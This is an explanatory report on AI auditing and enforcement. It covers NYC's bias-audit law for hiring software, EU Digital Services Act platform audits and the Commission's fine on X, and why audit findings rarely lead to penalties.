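# Consequences when AI audits miss harm or AI safety standards are breached

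## What counts as a failed AI audit or a breached safety standard?

In an AI audit, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software, and California will keep a public register of AI auditors from 2029. In December 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

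Audits sometimes pass AI systems that later hurt people, and companies sometimes break safety rules. The word "failure" covers several different events, and the right consequences depend a good deal on which one occurred.

### Standards, evaluations, audits and certificates

A standard is a written requirement for a system or a company. Some standards are statutes. Others come from expert bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, and usually bind a company only once a law or a contract adopts them. Companies also write standards for themselves. California requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks.

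An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might run ten thousand invented résumés through a hiring tool and record the scores. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap between groups is too large. An audit is broader and may use evaluations as one input. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims so that others can rely on the conclusion. Usage varies, though. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US Department of Commerce, treats audits as one kind of evaluation and uses the word "audit" only for independent evaluations.

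Some auditors would add that an audit has to end in a definite result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who had carried out audits under the New York law, defines audit criteria as a set of conditions that a system must meet in full to pass. The auditor must be able to obtain the evidence needed to check each one. An impact assessment, by contrast, typically ends in a ranked list of risks. A clear result lets regulators and customers act on an audit without redoing it, but it also means that most people will hear only that a system passed, and not what conditions it had to meet.

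Conformity assessment is the European procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before sale. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a signed declaration of conformity, a CE label and an entry in an EU database before they reach the market. In certain cases, such as biometric systems, a notified body (a private body that a member state has authorised to do this work) examines the documents and procedures. Otherwise the developer assesses its own product. Goodman treats conformity assessment as narrower than an audit, since it checks only whether a product fulfils specified requirements.

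Certification is a formal statement that a product, an organisation or a person meets a standard. A state can also give auditors a kind of certificate. Under SB 813, a California law, a state agency will designate some bodies as independent verification organizations (IVOs), meaning they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author.

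| | Who commissions and pays | Who does the work | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A legislature, a standards body or the company itself | Officials, expert committees or company staff | Auditors, regulators, courts |
| Evaluation | Usually the developer, sometimes a government institute | Company staff, outside testers or the institute | The developer; the public sees selected results |
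| Third-party audit | Usually the audited company, even where a law demands the audit | An outside auditor | The company, sometimes a regulator; the public at most a summary |
| Certification | The company or person who wants the certificate | A certifying body | Customers and business partners |
| Conformity assessment | The developer | The developer or a notified body | Regulators and buyers |

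Who pays for an audit and who can read it deserve the most attention. An auditor that depends on fees from the company it audits has a reason to please it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* accepts this arrangement, which is normal in financial auditing, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Auditors of frontier AI also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually let outsiders see non-public information only under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

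Two American states have made different choices about who receives audit reports. California's law setting up the register requires the auditor to deliver its report to the audited company, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In Illinois, the legislature passed a bill in 2026 that requires annual audits of large frontier developers and gives the state's attorney general and emergency management agency access to the reports. The bill also requires developers to publish a high-level summary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A regulator without access to the report may never learn of a problem it could have acted on.

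### One hiring tool and five failures

Suppose a software company (the developer) sells a supermarket chain (the deployer) a tool that ranks job applicants. An auditor passes the tool. A year later, a journalist discovers that it has been putting applicants over fifty near the bottom of the list, whatever their qualifications, and that the chain has interviewed almost none of them.

Those facts don't yet show who should answer for the harm. At least five different histories fit them.

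The tool that did the damage may never have been audited. The developer retrained its model in June, and the March audit covered the old version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. Whoever had the duty to commission a new audit is responsible here, not the auditor. Depending on the law, that may be the developer or the deployer. If no law required a new audit, it is up to legislators to close the gap.

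The auditor may also have done everything the contract required, if the contract covered sex and race but not age. If a statute lists the characteristics to test, lawmakers left age out. If the developer negotiated the list, the developer left it out, and it matters whether it had reason to suspect a problem. The supermarket chain may have made its own mistake by treating a pass on two characteristics as proof that the tool was fair in general. AB 1405, in CalMatters' text, requires auditors to state the scope and limitations of the audit. That helps anyone who sees the report, but the law gives rejected applicants no right to see it.

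In another version of the case, the contract covered age, but the auditor skipped the test, or ran it, saw the gap and left it out of the report to keep the client. The auditor is then the obvious person to pursue, through professional discipline or a negligence claim, which alleges that someone caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. The developer may share the blame, though, if it deceived the auditor with doctored test results. Auditors can test a system directly or check evidence that the company has prepared. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping, while checking documents may be more efficient in large engagements. Whether the auditor should have noticed the deception depends on how much assurance it promised. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI, of which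 only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

Now suppose the tool did treat all ages alike in March, but in September a large jobs site introduced a new résumé template. Younger applicants switched to it, older ones mostly kept the old layout, and the tool began to score the old layout lower. No test in March could have revealed this, and penalizing the auditor would do little except make other auditors more reluctant to take on such work. Arguably, the deployer or the developer should have been watching the tool's results after March. The applicants still lost their interviews, and strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm without proof of carelessness, is one way to compensate them.

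This history can be hard to tell from the one with the careless auditor. After the journalist's article, the age gap looks obvious, and people tend to assume a competent auditor would have seen it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the more limited job auditors have. The fairest evidence is a record of what the auditor tested and what it could have known at the time. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years.

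The last possibility is that the audit worked. The auditor found a modest age gap in March, passed the tool overall, and described the gap on page nine. The developer's managers filed the report and kept selling the tool, and the supermarket chain never received a copy. The version of AB 1405 carried by CalMatters requires an auditor who identifies a deficiency to describe measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate, but it does not require the company to adopt them. Responsibility falls on the managers who knew, and partly on the regulator if it also had the report. Goodman describes accountability as a chain that runs from information through independent evaluation to consequences such as liability and regulation. This case had the information and the evaluation but not the consequences.

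### A breach without harm, and harm without a breach

A breach of a standard is a failure to do what a law, a technical standard or a company's own safety framework requires, even if nobody is hurt. For example, a frontier developer's framework might require it to test before release whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If the developer skips the test once to meet a launch date and the model turns out to be harmless, that is a breach with no victim to compensate. A regulator may still want to act, because the next model released without the test might be dangerous, and because competitors who paid for their own tests will notice if the regulator does nothing.

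In the résumé template example, by contrast, older applicants suffered a loss even though the tool met every condition in its audit. A regulator who looks only for breaches of the audit standard will find none. The applicants may still have a claim under another law, such as a ban on age discrimination, and their loss is a reason to rewrite the standard.

Whether a company has breached a standard also depends on the standard's wording. A developer that writes its own framework can promise to run a named test before every release, which is easy to check, or to "take appropriate measures", which is almost impossible to break. Sometimes there is no standard yet. The six companies in the December 2026 agreement set dates in January for their control standards, as Stan reported, so their auditors are due to be hired before the standards are due.

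### Four kinds of consequence

A corrective order requires a company to repair, restrict, withdraw or delete a system. It is meant to stop the harm from continuing, so it makes sense even where nobody was at fault. The supermarket chain's tool should stop marking down older applicants whichever of the five histories is true.

A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for a breach. It is meant to deter companies by making skipping an audit cost more than doing one. Deterrence is a strong reason to penalize the managers who filed the report, but a weak reason to penalize a developer who could not have foreseen the new template. The state does not have to pass any of the money on to the applicants.

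Compensation is paid to injured people and aims to put them, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the harm. Its size depends on their loss, so a minor lapse can lead to a large award, and a flagrant breach that hurt nobody can lead to none.

Disciplining an auditor means reprimanding them, suspending them or removing them from the profession, and it protects the people who will rely on that auditor's next report. Under California's AB 1405, as published by CalMatters, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit" from 2029. This is an audit that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A state agency may remove an auditor who violates the law from the register, after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. It may also refer the case to the attorney general.

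### Public enforcement and private lawsuits

Either the state or the injured person can seek these consequences. In public enforcement, a regulator or an attorney general brings the case on behalf of everyone. Officials can often demand documents before filing a case, and they can act on a breach that has harmed no one. They can obtain penalties, corrective orders and, in some legal systems, money for victims. But they have limited staff and choose their cases, so a rejected applicant cannot make them take hers.

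The applicant decides for herself whether to bring a private lawsuit. She usually has to prove that she suffered a loss and that the tool caused it, and she or her lawyer pays for the case. She also needs to know that software ranked her application, which the employer may never have told her. If she wins, she receives the compensation, and the court may also order the company to change its conduct. Some statutes allow only the attorney general to enforce an audit requirement, so she cannot sue over the missing audit and has to base her claim on another law.

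## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the requirement, known as Local Law 144, in 2021, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. Since then, researchers have searched hundreds of employers' websites for audits, interviewed auditors and re-analysed the published results. New York State has also audited the city agency that enforces the law. The law's requirements are modest, and the public has still learned fairly little from it.

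### What the law requires

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or candidates for promotion, but only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. It covers employers that rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other sources, such as a recruiter's judgement. So an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each has to comply, but one that gives the score and an interview equal weight does not.

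The audit requirement covers software used for early screening, even if a person makes the final choice. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover software that searches résumé banks or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied. The requirement also applies only to jobs linked to an office in the city.

The employer or employment agency (the deployer) must ensure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The developer has no such duty. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, says this is partly because New York can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. A developer may still commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not work for,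 or have a significant financial interest in, the employer or the developer. Almost anyone else can do the audit, since the law does not require auditors to get the department's approval.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group and how each group fared. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use it and what it assesses.

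The department enforces these duties, and penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not define what counts as one violation. *Null Compliance* points out that it could be one tool, one applicant or one job posting. On the reading most generous to employers, a year of non-compliance costs at most $547,500. If every applicant counts separately, a large employer could owe many times that. Applicants have no right to sue over a missing audit, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

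### The impact ratio

The central number in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
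|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Women | 800 | 120 | 15% | 15% / 20% = 0.75 |

US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The tool in this example falls slightly short, and eight more women would have brought the ratio to 0.8.

Local Law 144 does not set a passing score, such as 0.8. According to the department's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer can publish a score of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply with it, although the employer may be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination.

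Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, and compares the shares in the same way. The department's rule gives the example of an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women looks acceptable at 0.82, but the tool does much worse on the ratios for combinations of sex and race, which the rule also requires. Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, against 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33.

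That example includes only 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, so a few people can change the ratio a lot. In another of the rule's invented tables, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Partly for this reason, the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, the smallest groups, often Indigenous applicants, may get no ratio.

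The law requires audits for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, disability, pregnancy or religion. The supermarket chain's tool from the previous section, which put applicants over fifty near the bottom of the list, could get perfect ratios in a Local Law 144 audit. This gap is serious because the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, concerned age.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

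In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students tried to find out how many employers were complying. For the paper *Null Compliance*, they searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both documents.

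The researchers were careful not to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

When the students found no audit on an employer's website, they couldn't tell whether the employer had broken the law. The employer might not use hiring software, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit and be keeping it private, or have posted it somewhere on the site where the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and some are legal. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers who had complied, but not those who had failed to, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

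The cause is the law's definition of a covered tool, which depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's output. Only the employer knows that. Two companies can buy the same product and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. An applicant who disagrees with an employer's conclusion has no formal way to challenge it. When the research team emailed employers to check its results, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

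The department kept the "substantially assist" test despite warnings from civil society groups that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed public comments on the proposed rule and found that these groups had asked the department to drop the test, while industry wanted to keep it.

*Null Compliance* suggests defining the covered tools by what they do. Any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking would need an audit, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. The researchers also want employers to file their reports in one public place. The present law provides no central collection, and the students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often found nothing.

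### Reasons to keep a bad audit private

An employer with a poor impact ratio has good reason not to publish it. The report could become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines, and the employer may never have to pay those fines. The law does not protect an employer that publishes bad results honestly.

The evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad audit results, but it doesn't prove that they are. Several auditors told the researchers about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The *Null Compliance* team also found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may just have stopped using the tool. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market,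 perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

Other employers avoided the problem by giving up the software. One told the *Null Compliance* team that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had moved away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. The law therefore changed behaviour to some extent, but it is unclear whether applicants benefited. The human recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was, and no one has to audit them.

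### What the auditors described

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly.

The auditors' most practical complaint was that they had trouble getting data. The employer has the legal duty to have the software audited, but the developer often holds the records an auditor needs and has no obligation to hand them over. Some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements. One described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a developer to get enough data for a proper audit.

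Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. The same interviewee said somebody acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some clients had never collected information on sex or ethnicity, and concluded that their tools could not be biased. The department forbids auditors to fill such gaps by guessing, but interviewees said people guessed anyway, often inferring race or sex from applicants' names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, as in the national population, which would make any impact ratio calculated from that assumption meaningless.

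Employers and auditors also interpreted independence loosely. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and called it independent, which is hard to reconcile with the rule. Several auditors sold advice on preparing for audits or fixing problems along with their audits. Two interviewees noted that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

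The interviews did find some benefits. One auditor said the law had pushed clients to think about responsible AI and to involve more of their staff in decisions about it. I discount this a little because auditors earn money from that kind of work, but the law still achieved something if it made a company measure its hiring software for the first time.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

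Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* found only nine ratios that low out of 386, but its sample was smaller and earlier, and it counted ratios rather than audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations), so low ratios can be fairly rare and still appear in half of all audits. With so many small groups, some ratios will also be low by chance. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

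The bigger problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those who had. Auditors have to report how many of these applicants there are but leave them out of the ratios.

In the hiring example above, suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, it selected 120 of 1,000 women, or 12%, and the impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate for women is 32% and the ratio rises to 1.60, so men become the disadvantaged group. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead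 that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some audits gave readers almost no information about the tool in use. The rule allows invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and the department sets no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will show no bias, except by chance, however biased the real tool is. The rule also lets employers pool their records, and an employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' data, so readers often could not tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that had posted it.

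Even with good data, the audit method for tools that score applicants can miss large disparities. It compares only the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer with hundreds of applicants may interview just the top tenth. A tool could place equal shares of two groups above the median and still fill the top tenth almost entirely from one of them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps between groups at every point in the range of scores.

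One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some that were missing demographic data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How the city enforced the law

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

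The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaints system and checked its reviews of individual companies. Timko and Schmidt give a detailed summary in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the company would probably benefit from stricter enforcement.

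The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the total at two in two years. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline and posing as members of the public with a problem about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

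I doubt a better helpline would have produced many more complaints, though. In its guidance, the department asks people to give the name and type of the tool and to explain the suspected violation. But an applicant whose employer has ignored the law will usually have received no notice, and so may not know a tool was used.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department never fully investigated these, so the true number could be lower. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped with the statistics.

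The department had taken its 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers with published audits. Those lists would have left out any employer that ignored the law completely, so the department checked only employers that had at least tried to comply.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller's office is right, much of the department's inactivity was a choice.

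In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, given how little anyone can learn from a missing audit. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of audits and more help from the technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff found.

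The department's general approach to enforcement has since changed. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner around the start of the year after working at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The department also has more money and staff. It is unclear how much of this effort has gone into hiring software. But the refusal to look for violators predates Levine, and if the Comptroller has read the law correctly, Levine could reverse it without new powers from the City Council.

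## Why do audit findings so rarely lead to penalties?

Most AI auditors report their findings only to the client, so nobody outside the company sees them. New York's enforcers, by contrast, could read the audits that employers had published. Even when a finding reaches a regulator, the company can go unpunished for years, because the regulator still has to gather proof, show that the company broke a rule and decide to bring a case.

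### Where findings stop

In one version of the hiring-tool case, the developer's managers ignored an age gap that the auditor had reported. That finding can lead to a civil penalty only if somebody tells a regulator, and the auditor normally has no duty to do so. It works under a contract with the developer, and its job ends when it delivers the report. California's register of auditors won't change this, since under AB 1405 the report goes to the audited company.

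Audit contracts often forbid the auditor to share findings with anyone but the client. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people working on or around AI audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, only four linked to any results, and several said that confidentiality agreements prevented them. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, said in an interview that clients "simply won't hire me" if she demands disclosure.

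Few of these auditors were fully independent. Sixteen had worked as contractors for the company they audited, twelve had worked as its employees, and eleven had audited a company without a contract (some had done more than one). Without a regulator's backing, they depended on the company's goodwill. About 65% said they lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. The survey is old by the standards of this field, and most respondents were American. They answered before New York began to enforce its law, so the figures describe auditing when it was almost entirely voluntary.

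Even a public audit report can lead to a penalty only if it describes a breach of some rule or standard. New York's bias audit law sets no passing score, so even a very poor score does not violate it. Recognised standards could fill such gaps, but only 7% of the auditors Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and reviewed the 58 that dealt with audits of whole AI systems, which look at how a model works with other software, its surroundings and the people using it. Fewer than 5% of the 58 referred to an established standard or certification. Together, they used more than 28 approaches to assess 33 qualities. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and most had no independent outside auditor. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete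 specific training before they can certify anything.

The review covers only one kind of audit, and its searches ended in November 2024. About two-thirds of its documents propose an audit method without applying it, so the review is better evidence about researchers than about commercial auditors. Still, a regulator trying to prove that a system fell below accepted practice would struggle to establish what that practice was.

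Even when a breach is clear, an authority needs staff and evidence to prove it, and New York's department said it was short of resources. Officials may also decide not to act, perhaps because they think a warning would fix the problem faster, they would lose in court, or the political backlash would be too great.

A serious finding leads to a penalty only if it gets past all five obstacles: the auditor's silence, the confidentiality clause, the vague standard, the shortage of staff and evidence, and the authority's discretion. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the findings that reach each obstacle get past it. Then about 3% end in a penalty (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03). A law that sent every report to the regulator and made it public would remove the first two obstacles and raise the share to 12.5%, a large improvement, though most findings would still go unpunished.

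### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes close to such a law. It regulates online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertisements, although it isn't specifically an AI law.

Each of these large platforms must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must recommend practical steps if the overall opinion is not positive. The platform must then adopt an implementation report within a month, either accepting the recommendations or justifying a different approach. It sends the audit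 and implementation reports to the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms. The platform also publishes both reports within three months, without confidential material.

A negative opinion carries no penalty in itself. The Commission has to open its own proceedings, send the platform preliminary findings and consider the reply before it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

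Nearly every platform audited under the Digital Services Act (DSA) gets a negative opinion, but penalties have been much rarer. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the first round of audits, in 2024, covered 19 platforms, and every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms that had published their reports received negative opinions. KPMG, one of the main DSA auditors, counted 15 Commission investigations in its review of the 2025 audits. Three had finished, two with binding commitments from the platform and one with a fine.

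One reason is that a negative audit opinion can mean very little, because a negative conclusion on a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. Google (2025) complained that it had complied with 94% of its audited obligations and still failed overall, and that a negative conclusion might concern only how a company documents its compliance. Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but an overall grade that almost every company fails doesn't help a regulator decide which ones to pursue.

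The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. KPMG found that 43% of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell users who report content what the platform decided and how to contest it. In November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and to complain about moderation, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). The auditors seem to have examined the right area, but the overlap doesn't establish that their reports prompted the case.

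Auditors have been much less useful on the Act's vaguest duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections or public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process. For example, a platform must do a new risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but they avoided saying that any particular launch had needed one, because they would have had to decide for themselves what counts as critical.

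Auditors also avoided giving conclusions where the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG told its members that they should often give no conclusion on a duty under investigation, since the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of the Commission's investigations.

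X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the group's advice. It gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk and listed basic gaps in how the company had assessed its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but couldn't produce the assessment.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. One reason it gave was that the Commission was investigating and FTI's findings might conflict with the eventual decision. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on anything the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some other audit regimes require it periodically. X had met its duty to have an audit, but the public learned less from the second audit than from the first.

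### How the Commission built its case against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the breaches included a paid "blue checkmark" that deceived users and a public advertisement database that was unreliable and hard to search. The Commission also found that X had obstructed researchers' access to its data.

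The Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023 and adopted its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. FTI's audit report is dated 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), so the audit did not start this case.

Most of the evidence in the X decision came from the Commission's own work. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes information requests to X, interviews, outside studies and tests by Commission staff. The staff found, for instance, that X's advertising database made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. When the staff bypassed the delay, they got reports in 15 seconds. A French research institute had also checked a sample of advertisements that X users in France had seen, and found only 58% of them in the database.

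In its defence, X pointed out that FTI had given it a positive conclusion on the database. The European Commission replied in its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that it did not have to accept the outcome of an audit "at face-value", and then used the audit against X. The Act requires platforms to let outside software query the database directly. FTI had passed X on this duty even though its staff had received an error message when they tried such a query and had written that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user".

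The auditor's grade was counterproductive here because X could use it as a defence, but the auditor's test results had some value. X had argued that the evidence of faulty direct access came only from the Commission's own trials and two researchers. The failed test by FTI, which X itself had hired, added to that evidence.

The case also gives an idea of how much work enforcement takes. The Commission told X that it had mainly gathered its own evidence because the alleged breaches were "self-explanatory". Even so, almost two years passed between the opening of proceedings and the fine. The Commission sent X five requests for information before the preliminary findings, gave X's advisers access to a file of about 3,800 documents, and wrote a 183-page decision.

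Breaches of the systemic-risk duties are much harder to prove, and the Commission was still investigating X for such breaches when it imposed the fine. Albert attributes the slow pace partly to the complexity of the rules and partly to politics, since the Commission could expect retaliation from American technology companies and the Trump administration.

### More inspections without more penalties

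If regulators lack staff, one remedy is to pay for more inspections. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly assigned about half of 960 industrial plants to receive extra inspections, which roughly doubled the rate of visits.

Inspectors found more violations at plants in the extra-inspection group, and the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite those plants for breaking pollution limits. But it was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them, such as closure, and their compliance improved only slightly.

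Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator normally chose its targets. It couldn't visit every plant often, so it concentrated on those it expected to be the worst. Half the plants received less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. It also saved its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The random visits turned up mostly moderate violations, at plants the regulator had been content to leave alone. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

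A low ratio of penalties to findings is therefore weaker evidence of poor enforcement than it seems. Audits under the DSA resemble the random visits in Gujarat in that they cover every large platform every year and produce long lists of failings, many of them moderate. Enforcement may still be good if the Commission can tell which few cases are the worst and pursues those, even though most findings will go unpunished.

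Gujarat's regulator could often guess which plants were dirty, but New York's department had no such knowledge of hiring software and reviewed only companies that had already published audits. A regulator without that knowledge might learn more from random inspections than Gujarat's did, because it does not yet know who the serious violators are. But it would also have to be willing to penalize them, and extra inspections alone did not make Gujarat's regulator more willing to do so.

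### Paperwork in place of compliance

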